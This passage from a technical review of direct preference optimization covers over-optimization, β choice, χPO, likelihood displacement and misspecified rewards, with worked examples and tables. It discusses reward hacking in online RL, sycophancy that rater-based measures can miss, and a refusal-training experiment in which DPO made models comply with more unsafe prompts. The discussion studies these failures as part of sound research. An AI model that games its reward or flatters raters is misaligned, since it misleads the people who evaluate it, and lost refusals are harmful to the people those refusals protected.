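
Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to 100 possible next tokens. All have a true value of 0, but the policy wrongly assigns one of them a value of 1. The estimated value of the partial answer is then 0.02 if β is 1, but 0.54 if β is 0.1. The larger error at the smaller β would explain why weakly constrained runs decline soonest, though the researchers did not measure such errors in their language models.

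Nguyen and colleagues focus more on the constraint itself. The DPO loss discourages large changes in the log-ratios of the dataset's answers. Near the start of training, this works like a KL penalty because the policy still writes answers much like those in the data. Once the policy has moved away from those answers, the same term no longer measures how far it has moved. In an example with four possible answers, this term and a true KL penalty pushed the policy in nearly the same direction when β was large, but could push it in opposite directions when β was small.

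### Raising β and stopping early

The simplest remedy is a larger β, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model but also limits how much the policy can improve. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports problems at both extremes in a model that had to produce audio settings in a strict format. With a small β, DPO damaged the format, while GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, preserved it in every test, even with no KL penalty. With a very large β, the constraint interfered with learning the format.

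Developers who compare such results need to check what β means in each paper. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, which is the opposite of the usual reading. A larger β increases the gradient in the first few updates, so it can look like stronger pressure in a short run.

Choosing β does not fix the KL distance between the trained model and its reference model. In the runs by Rafailov and colleagues, that distance kept growing throughout training at the same β. Nathan Lambert suggests in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that direct methods make over-optimization easier to manage because developers can work with fixed KL distances, but developers have to measure the distance and stop the run themselves.

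Other remedies change the constraint during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests a variant called ε-DPO on HH-RLHF with β between 0.01 and 0.5. ε-DPO's best result was better than DPO's, and it performed better at the same divergence than TR-DPO, which updates the reference model as training proceeds.

Nguyen and colleagues keep the reference model fixed but weight each pair's loss. For each answer, they divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, then multiply the two ratios to get the weight. In theory, this importance weight lets the fixed dataset stand in for fresh samples from the policy. If the logs of a pair's two ratios are 2 and −1, its weight is e^1, or about 2.7. If later training lowers the logs to −5 and −10, the weight falls to about 0.0000003 and the pair has almost no further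 effect.

Very large weights would make training unstable, so the method caps them. (The printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the limit, which would set a minimum instead, so implementers should follow the text.) On summaries with β at 0.01, the weights shrank until training effectively stopped, at a KL divergence of about 30. The method is a form of automatic early stopping, but it responds to how far the policy has moved from the dataset's answers and doesn't measure whether the new answers are good.

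### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is the wrong kind of constraint, however strong it is. If rewards lie between 0 and *R*, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β can make an answer up to about e^(*R*/β) times as probable as it was under the reference model. With *R* at 1 and β at 0.1, that is a factor of 22,000. One mistaken reward can therefore make an answer common even if it was so rare that the data contain no information about it.

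They add a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm. The best policy can then raise an answer's probability only by a factor of roughly 1 + *R*/β, or 11 in the same example. Repeating DPO's derivation with both penalties gives a loss that differs from DPO's in one function:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\, \phi\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\Big) - \beta\, \phi\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)\Big)\Big], \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

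DPO computes an answer's implicit reward from log *z*, where *z* is the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. χPO uses *z* + log *z* instead, and also clips the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. When *z* is large, the added *z* dominates, so a small rise in probability produces a large implicit reward. When *z* is close to zero, the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves like DPO. χPO therefore limits how far training can raise an answer's probability, but hardly changes how far training can lower it.

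An example adapted from the paper shows the difference. The reference model gives answer A half the time, B and C 0.5% of the time each, and D otherwise. A is worth 0.5, B is worth 1, and C and D are worth nothing. Developers know all this except which of the two rare answers is the good one. With 100 comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears in the data. Suppose this happens and the fitted reward wrongly favours C. With β at 0.1, the two methods end up with these policies:

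| Policy | Chance of A | Chance of C | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| χPO | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

DPO ends with a lower average than the model it started from. DPO and χPO use the same wrong reward, but χPO prevents an untested answer from getting most of the probability. Raising β to 0.2 would also help DPO in this example, bringing its average to 0.42. Huang and colleagues use a more complex example to prove that, in general, no choice of β gives DPO a guarantee comparable to χPO's.

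The main theorem bounds how far χPO falls short of any other policy chosen for comparison. With a suitable β, this bound depends on how well the data cover that one policy, whereas DPO's corresponding bound depends on coverage of every policy the model could represent. In the example, a policy that always gives A has a coverage constant of 2, and one that always gives B has a constant of 200, so χPO needs about 100 times as much data to come equally close to the second.

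The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference model wrote the answers, that the policy can represent the optimum, and that implicit rewards stay within a limit. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2*R*), so it can be very loose. The researchers prove that no method can offer the same guarantee for more general preferences, such as those with cycles. Even under their assumptions, they know of no way to find the best β from the preference data.

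The argument also applies to classic RLHF, because PPO normally uses the same KL penalty. Huang and colleagues show that replacing it with a chi-squared penalty gives RLHF a similar guarantee. On this account, part of DPO's over-optimization problem comes from the objective it shares with RLHF.

Nguyen and colleagues, who were developing a rival method, tested χPO independently. On summaries with β at 0.01, χPO was the only earlier remedy that avoided over-optimization. DPO with an added supervised loss on the chosen answers still over-optimized, which fits a proof by Huang and colleagues that this popular combination lacks χPO's guarantee. With a more usual β of 0.05, the results were mixed.

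| Method | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with a supervised loss | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| DPO with importance weights | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

χPO did better than DPO on one of the three tests and worse on the other two. Its protection matters most when the constraint is weak, and a developer who already uses a moderate β and stops in time may gain little from it.

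### Does caution backfire later?

Some developers follow offline training with online reinforcement learning. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a larger β in the first stage leads to more reward hacking in the second. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each resulting model further against three small reward models while tracking its accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems. Their measure of hacking damage rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146.

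The design cannot support the claim. The paper reports only one run for each β. Three results would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, so the ordering is not significant at the 5% level, although the paper says it is. The strength of the KL penalty in the online stage also depended on β, so changing β changed both stages.

The damage measure is also unreliable. It divides the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts one result from the other, and adds up only the positive differences. In the run with the smallest β, the difference fell as low as −3 million, which didn't count as damage because it was negative. A difference that large suggests that a starting value was close to zero.

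The evidence doesn't support the proposed mechanism either. The paper says that a large β narrows the range of the policy's answers, but the measured entropy, which indicates that range, was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three cases. The proof in its appendix shows entropy rising with β, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to establish. This experiment gives no reason to choose a smaller β, though the question is worth testing properly, with a fixed online penalty and several runs per setting.

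### A stopping procedure

The evidence supports treating the stopping point as something to measure in each project, since it varies with the model, the loss and β.

1. Before training, choose an outside measure of quality and a set of prompts that appear nowhere in the preference data.
2. Train with several values of β, for example from 0.01 to 0.5, and save checkpoints often during the first half of the data.
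3. At each checkpoint, generate answers to the prompts. Use them to estimate both the KL divergence from the reference model and the quality of the answers.
4. Plot quality against the square root of the divergence, and also against the amount of training. Stop a run once quality has clearly fallen over several checkpoints.
5. Choose the checkpoint with the lowest divergence among those whose quality is close to the best, and test it again on new prompts.

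The second test matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points with 256 prompts, as in the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, and about 1.6 with 1,000. Saved checkpoints also matter because damage may not be reversible. *The Viscosity of Logic* reports that a model's scores on fixed tests of ability depended on the path training had taken.

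Several quantities that training software commonly records are poor guides to when to stop.

| Quantity | Why it misleads |
|---|---|
| DPO loss | Among models of the same size, it had no clear relationship with win rate |
| Accuracy of the implicit reward | The same; IPO's weak correlation came entirely from larger models doing better on both |
| Margin between chosen and rejected answers | It can keep growing while answers get worse |
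| Average implicit reward of the policy's own answers | It equals β times the KL divergence, so it rises with any movement |
| KL divergence alone | It measures how far the policy has moved but not whether the move helped |

The outside measure should come from a source that did not supply the training labels. If GPT-4 labelled the pairs, the win rates it assigns may keep rising as the policy learns its biases. Human judges are the best check on a few final candidates, and a cheaper judge can assess the rest. Where possible, developers should add tests with clear right and wrong results, such as whether facts are accurate, code works or an answer follows a required format, and compare answers of similar length.

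The gold-model experiments have the same limitation. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. If raters reward flattery, a measure based on their judgments can keep rising after the model has become too sycophantic.

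## When the preferred answer itself becomes less likely

During DPO training, the chosen answers in the dataset often become less probable than they were at the start. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, defining it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss also falls. Because a model's probabilities add up to 1, other answers must become more probable. They call the displacement benign if those other answers are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

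### Why the loss allows it

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. In the earlier worked example, the chosen answer's log-probability rose from −42 to −40 and the rejected answer's fell from −49 to −50, which gave a margin of 0.3. If the log-probabilities had instead fallen to −52 and −62, the margin and the loss would be the same, but the chosen answer would be about 22,000 times less probable than under the reference model.

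A separate reward model can harmlessly lower the scores of both the preferred and rejected answers. DPO, however, computes its scores from the probabilities the language model assigns to those answers, so lowering both scores makes other answers more likely.

In their 2024 study of over-optimization, Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal example with three possible answers. There are two preference labels, one for the first answer over the second and one for the reverse, and nobody has judged the third answer. If the reference model gave the first two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does the same. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) meet this condition, but (0, 0, 1) also meets it in the limit, with all the probability on the answer nobody has judged.

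The general argument uses some linear algebra. Write each comparison as a vector *q* with an entry for every possible answer: 1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for the rest. The loss depends on the policy only through the products

$$q \cdot (\log \pi_{\theta} - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In the three-answer case, the vectors are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Adding (−5, −5, 0) to the log-probabilities doesn't change their dot product with either vector, because the two fives cancel. Changes with this property make up the null space of the data. The first two answers are now both less likely, and the third answer's probability can rise to make up the difference without affecting the loss, because both vectors have a zero in its place.

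Rafailov and colleagues use contradictory labels to create this freedom, but a single comparison also leaves the two answers' probabilities free to rise or fall together. The contradiction gives the DPO loss a minimum. With only one comparison, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whether the two probabilities are high or low. If every answer's probability were a free parameter, a dataset with one pair for each of 60,000 prompts would fix 60,000 differences but not the overall level of any pair.

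The researchers also trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, using a single preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability from the paths in the data to paths outside it. IPO's finite target therefore does not prevent displacement.

The null-space argument shows that the loss permits displacement, but not that training causes it. If a model could adjust the score of each complete answer separately, a DPO step would always make the chosen answer more probable. Displacement must therefore happen because answers share the network's parameters, so an update that changes one answer's score also changes the scores of others.

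### Why similar answers fall together

A language model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, its unembedding. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Razin and colleagues show that training a model to prefer one token to another moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

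Training to prefer one word over another moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the first word's unembedding minus the second's, which can lead away from both. Suppose each unembedding were a single number for how negative the word is: 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives −1, so training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding away from negative words. For each unit of movement, the logit of "No" falls by 2, that of "Never" by 3, and that of "Yes" rises by 2. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" also becomes more likely relative to both.

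Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give one-word answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
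|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes" and "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

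A larger fall in the preferred answer's probability does not necessarily mean more harm. Llama's "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but mostly to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. The harmful cases were those where the chosen and rejected words meant nearly the same thing. Displacement also occurred with IPO and in models trained without supervised fine-tuning, which rules out several earlier explanations that depended on long answers, large datasets or the fine-tuning stage.

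### The CHES score

For answers of more than one token, the hidden embeddings along each answer matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a score from them, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let *H_w* be the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position of the chosen answer, and *H_l* the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

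A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. If *H_w* is (2, 0) and *H_l* is (3, 1), the score is 6 − 4 = 2. If *H_l* is (0, 2), the score is 0 − 4 = −4. The derivation simplifies real training by treating each hidden embedding as a free parameter and setting a group of coefficients to one. In practice, these coefficients are mostly positive.

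To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in the UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm datasets by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the probability of the chosen answers fell more in the higher-scoring groups for every model. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen answers became more probable.

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had earlier suggested in *Smaug* (2024) that displacement arises when the two answers differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues repeated their test with edit distance in place of CHES, and the chosen answers became more probable in nearly every group, so edit distance did not identify the harmful pairs in general instruction data. It might still work in a dataset of near-identical answers, such as mathematical solutions that differ in one step.

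### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

Safety training often starts with a model that already refuses most harmful requests. Razin and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. Each model generated two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or non-refusals. A refusal counted as better than a non-refusal, and if both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

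Since the models already refused so often, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. DPO on these pairs cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For some prompts, a model that had written two refusals before training complied afterward. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain this, because refusal was the only goal of the training.

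Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training on either kind of matched pair alone also reduced refusals. Longer rejected answers tend to raise the score, so the researchers adjusted it for length. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when larger shares were kept.

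The experiment covers two fairly small models and one narrow goal, but it is the clearest evidence that displacement can give training the opposite of its intended effect. It also shows that accurate labels do not always prevent this, since preferring the better of two refusals is a reasonable judgement.

### Probability squeezed onto likely answers

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) analyses the side effects of pushing an answer's probability down. A gradient step against one token lowers its logit and raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its own current probability, so the most probable of them gains most. The table shows two large steps from the same starting point, one against an unlikely token and one against a fairly likely token.

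| Next token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

In the first case, A gained nine percentage points. D had only one to lose, so nearly all of the gain came from B and C, which the step did not target. In the second case, most of A's gain came from B itself. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and show that it is worst when the rejected answer is already improbable, as it often is when another model wrote it. In DPO, the push on the chosen answer counteracts the effect wherever both answers continue the same text. After the answers diverge, the rejected answer's tokens follow different text from the chosen answer's, and the shared network can carry the effect over to the chosen answer.

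Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer. All these answers became less probable during DPO. Paraphrases of the chosen answer lost probability faster than the chosen answer itself, so the probability was not simply moving to other ways of saying the same thing.

They then added up the log-probabilities of the most probable next token at each position in the chosen answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The policy was concentrating probability on the tokens that were already most likely, which may explain why some DPO models repeat phrases. Eight passes is far more than usual, so a normal run would show a weaker effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same squeezing in models that handle images as well as text, and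 links it to rejected answers that are too easy to tell apart from the chosen ones.

Any method that lowers the probability of bad answers can cause squeezing, not just DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, and defines a score for finding harmful tokens before each update. But online methods have an advantage because the policy soon samples the answers that gained probability, so training can correct them.

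### Does the gradient favour the rejected answer?

Two other analyses attribute this to an imbalance in DPO's gradient. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the loss lowers the rejected answer's probability faster than it raises the chosen one's. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.01, the gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability is 20 times as large as the gradient with respect to the chosen one's. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit while the chosen answer's gradient vanishes.

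These calculations are correct, but they take the derivative with respect to probabilities, which a network does not adjust directly. The network's update multiplies each derivative by the answer's probability, which exactly cancels the imbalance. DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are therefore equal in size and opposite in sign. Yan and colleagues argue that reward models avoid the problem because their two scores receive balanced gradients, but DPO's implicit rewards receive balanced gradients too.

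A more convincing part of their explanation is that chosen and rejected answers share many tokens and patterns, so making the rejected answer less likely also makes the chosen one less likely. In a related result, Kim and colleagues found that a single training step that made the chosen answer more likely did the same for an answer with a similar meaning but barely changed the probability of an unrelated one.

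### When a fall is expected

Rafailov and colleagues reply that developers should expect the chosen answers to become less probable. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on those answers first, so the answers resemble samples from it. Their average log-ratio is then roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta}\big)$$

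Over answers sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is zero when the two models match and negative when they differ. Suppose the reference model gives each of two good answers half the time, and training shifts them to 80% and 20%. The average log-ratio is then −0.22, although no probability has moved to a bad answer.

To see whether the fall in the chosen answers' probability mattered, Rafailov and colleagues compared it with the win rates from their summarization runs. As the probability fell, win rates rose at first and then dropped, forming the same hump as a plot of quality against KL divergence. They conclude that some fall is necessary for improvement. More exactly, a policy has to change to improve, and under this training procedure changing it lowers the average probability of the chosen answers.

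The reply concerns only an average, so it doesn't show which answers became more likely. It also assumes that the chosen answers are typical of the reference model. In the refusal experiment they were the better of two samples, so successful training could have made them more likely, as it did when Razin and colleagues used human-labelled answers.

Whether a drop in the chosen answer's probability does harm depends mostly on how good the similar answers are. An open question in a chat has many good answers, and Razin and colleagues take DPO's success in general instruction-following as a sign that such drops are often harmless there. A drop is riskier when the chosen answer is a refusal, because the obvious alternative is to comply. There is a similar risk when answers must follow a strict format. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* suggests that DPO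 damaged the format of the model's audio settings because the dataset contained no malformed outputs to reject.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to add a supervised loss on the chosen answer. In the worked example, log-probabilities of −40 and −52 for the chosen answer gave the same DPO loss. A supervised term with a weight of 0.01 would add 0.40 to the loss at −40 and 0.52 at −52, so training would favour the more likely answer. The term prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering did better. It helps keep the wording of the chosen answers likely, but it doesn't protect the quality of new answers. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, DPO with a supervised term still over-optimized.

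DPO-Positive, proposed in *Smaug*, adds a penalty to the DPO loss to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) point out in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that penalties of this kind add a setting, the penalty's weight. If the weight is too low, the probability still falls, and if it is too high, training becomes imitation of the chosen answers.

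Yan and colleagues used a smaller β for the rejected answer than for the chosen one, so that training would reduce the rejected answer's probability less strongly. This method beat DPO, IPO and SLiC on mathematics. In a test on poems, however, reducing the rejected answer's β from 0.1 to below 0.08 brought no consistent gain.

Filtering by CHES changes the data instead of the loss. It needs only one pass of the model over the dataset, but the scores are specific to that model. In the refusal experiment, filtering worked only after discarding at least 85% of the pairs. Where answers fall into clear types, such as refusals and non-refusals, developers could first check how many pairs contain two answers of the same type.

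Fresh samples from the policy should reduce squeezing, because the policy already assigns them higher probability. Yan and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with two Baichuan2 models. For on-policy answers, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight samples from the starting model. Off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions, and off-policy rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B. The table gives the share of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks.

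| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Both models did best with fully on-policy pairs, and the rejected answers' probability also fell most slowly with those pairs. But the larger model did almost as well with fully off-policy pairs, and the sources also differed in quality and style. The common practice of pairing a correct textbook solution with the model's own mistake barely helped either model.

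The refusal experiment shows that sampling answers from the starting model does not by itself prevent displacement. Both answers in every pair came from the model, yet displacement was severe because the two answers were alike in so many pairs. A developer may therefore need both to use fresh samples, which helps avoid answers that are too improbable under the model, and to filter out pairs whose answers are too similar.

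If new samples are too expensive, Ren and Sutherland suggest fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers less improbable, so when DPO pushes them down, the probability of other answers falls less. Before DPO, the model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned on the chosen answers alone. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The method suits data in which both answers are reasonable, because the initial fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the rejected answers, even harmful ones.

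### A loss designed to resist displacement

Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to the shape of the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also fits a weaker objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If *t* is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, the answer contributes to the KL penalty in proportion to *t* log *t*. This is zero at *t* = 1 but lowest at *t* = 1/e, or about 0.37. A penalty that covers only the dataset's answers is therefore lowest when each answer's probability falls to about 37% of its value under the reference model. The full KL divergence offsets this by also counting the answers whose probability rises.

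If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the optimum of the weaker objective puts every dataset answer at or below 37%. The same argument gives 57% for χPO, where its penalty is lowest. Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which replaces *t* log *t* with ½(log *t*)², whose lowest point is at *t* = 1. They prove that a lowest point at 1 or above is necessary to rule out this kind of displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

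They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for up to four passes and had GPT-4 compare the results with the starting model's summaries.

| Passes | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

The probability of chosen answers still fell under SquaredPO, but by much less, and the most extreme falls disappeared. SquaredPO avoided damaging the model, but its win rate near 50% means that the model was only about as good as when it started, and none of the other methods improved it much either.

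The comparison also used a β of 0.01, which constrains the two losses very differently. To reach a margin of 3, DPO must move the two log-ratios 300 apart. SquaredPO reaches it when the chosen answer's log-ratio is still 0 and the rejected answer's is about −4.3. A much larger β might have kept the chosen answer from becoming less likely under DPO too.

### What to log

The margin alone cannot reveal displacement, so developers need separate measurements, ideally on held-out pairs as well as training pairs.

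| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen and rejected answers, separately | Both fall while the margin grows |
| Distribution of the chosen answers' log-ratios | A few very large falls behind a moderate average |
| Log-probability of paraphrases of the chosen answers | They fall at least as fast as the chosen answers |
| Log-probability of the most likely token at each position | A rapid rise |
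| Refusals, valid formats or correct results in newly sampled answers | A fall from the starting model's rate |

Measurements taken early in training can miss a later fall in the chosen answer's probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots an example in which the chosen answer's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected answer's falls throughout. Once a fall has begun, further training is unlikely to reverse it. In Pipano and colleagues' DPO run, 99.63% of the chosen answers that became less probable in the first pass became even less probable in each of the next three.

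Developers should use the measurements on newly sampled answers to decide whether to stop training, because only those measurements show which answers became more likely. In the refusal experiment, a developer who sampled answers to a few hundred unsafe prompts at each checkpoint would have seen the refusal rate drop even as the loss improved.

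## When the model cannot represent the reward it is fitted to

The shared parameters behind likelihood displacement also limit which policies training can produce. DPO's derivation assumes an unrestricted policy, but a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can express only some distributions over answers and only some implicit rewards. If the true reward is not among them, the model is what statisticians call misspecified, and DPO can only fit a different reward.

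*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that the substitute reward depends on which pairs appear most often in the dataset. In some cases it leaves the policy worse than the reference model, even with unlimited accurate labels.

### The reward DPO settles for

Let *R* be the set of implicit rewards that the model can express, and let *n(y, y′)* be the number of times the dataset compares answers *y* and *y′*. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the implicit reward that minimizes the expected DPO loss is

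$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in R} \sum_{y,\,y'} n(y,y')\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P^{*}(y \succ y') \,\|\, P_{r}(y \succ y')\big)$$

Here *P\** is the true chance that people prefer *y* to *y′*, and *P_r* is the chance that the reward *r* predicts. The KL divergence compares these chances, not two distributions over answers. If *R* contains the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, a better fit on one pair can mean a worse fit on another, and DPO gives more weight to pairs with more comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as projecting the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express.

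The second stage of classic RLHF instead averages the reward over the policy's own answers, so once the reward model is accurate, the comparison counts have no further influence.

### A case with three answers

Their example has one prompt and three answers, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. A single parameter θ controls the policy:

$$\pi_{\theta} \propto (e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1)$$

The reference model has θ = 0 and gives each answer a third of the time, for an expected reward of 2. A negative θ makes answer 2, the best one, more likely and answer 1 less likely, and a positive θ does the opposite. No value of θ makes answers 1 and 2 both more likely than answer 3, so the policy cannot express the true order.

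The implicit reward of answer 1 exceeds that of answer 3 by βθ, and the true reward gap is 1. If nearly all comparisons are between these two answers, DPO sets βθ to about 1. The figures below are calculated from the example with β = 10. The RLHF row assumes that the reward model has learned the true rewards.

| Policy | θ | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
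| Reference model | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.000 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.968 |
| Classic RLHF | about −0.05 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 2.017 |

DPO has correctly learned that people prefer answer 1 to answer 3, but this policy can only express that preference by making the best answer the least likely one.

The reference model gives each answer a third of the time, so poor coverage is not the cause. The guarantee that Song and colleagues proved under global coverage doesn't help here, because it is useful only when the implicit reward is close to the true one. At the exact minimum of the loss, a worse answer gains probability at the expense of a better one. This differs from likelihood displacement, in which the chosen and rejected answers can both lose probability to others.

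In this example, DPO moves in the wrong direction if the dataset compares answers 1 and 3 more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs, whatever the value of β. Gopalan and colleagues ran it with 50 comparisons of answers 1 and 3 and five of each of the other pairs. DPO reached θ = 0.40 and lowered the expected reward by about 0.1. IPO and DPO-Positive also moved in the wrong direction, but less far. With ten comparisons of every pair, DPO reached θ = −0.43 and raised the expected reward by 0.17.

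The example proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, and it may be able to fit nearly all the pairs in the dataset if its parameters far outnumber them. The wider analysis also relies on an approximation accurate only near the reference model, when β is large.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair based on the fact that many different rewards lead RLHF to the same policy. A small change in θ moves probability between answers 1 and 2 and hardly affects answer 3. Adding the same amount to the rewards of answers 1 and 2, or any amount to that of answer 3, therefore leaves the best θ almost unchanged. The true reward can be split into two parts:

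$$(2, 3, 1) = (-0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0) + (2.5,\, 2.5,\, 1)$$

The part (−0.5, 0.5, 0) is, up to a constant, the implicit reward of the policy with θ at −0.05 and β at 10, which is the RLHF solution. The part (2.5, 2.5, 1) has almost no effect on the best θ, but DPO tries to fit it anyway. AuxDPO gives each answer in the dataset a trainable offset δ that can absorb this part:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(\beta\rho_i + \delta_{w,i} - \delta_{l,i}\big) + \lambda\, \Big\lVert \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i} \big(\delta_{w,i}\, g_{w,i} + \delta_{l,i}\, g_{l,i}\big) \Big\rVert^2$$

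As before, ρ is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. Each *g* is the gradient of an answer's log-probability under the reference model, which is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. The penalty keeps the weighted sum of these gradients near zero. Without it, the offsets could fit the labels by themselves, leaving the policy nothing to learn.

In the three-answer runs, AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 with both skewed and balanced counts, so it removed the dependence on the counts. But DPO's results in those runs match a β of 1, and the exact RLHF optimum at that β is near θ = −1.0. AuxDPO moved θ in the right direction but only about half the distance, because its approximation is poor when β is small.

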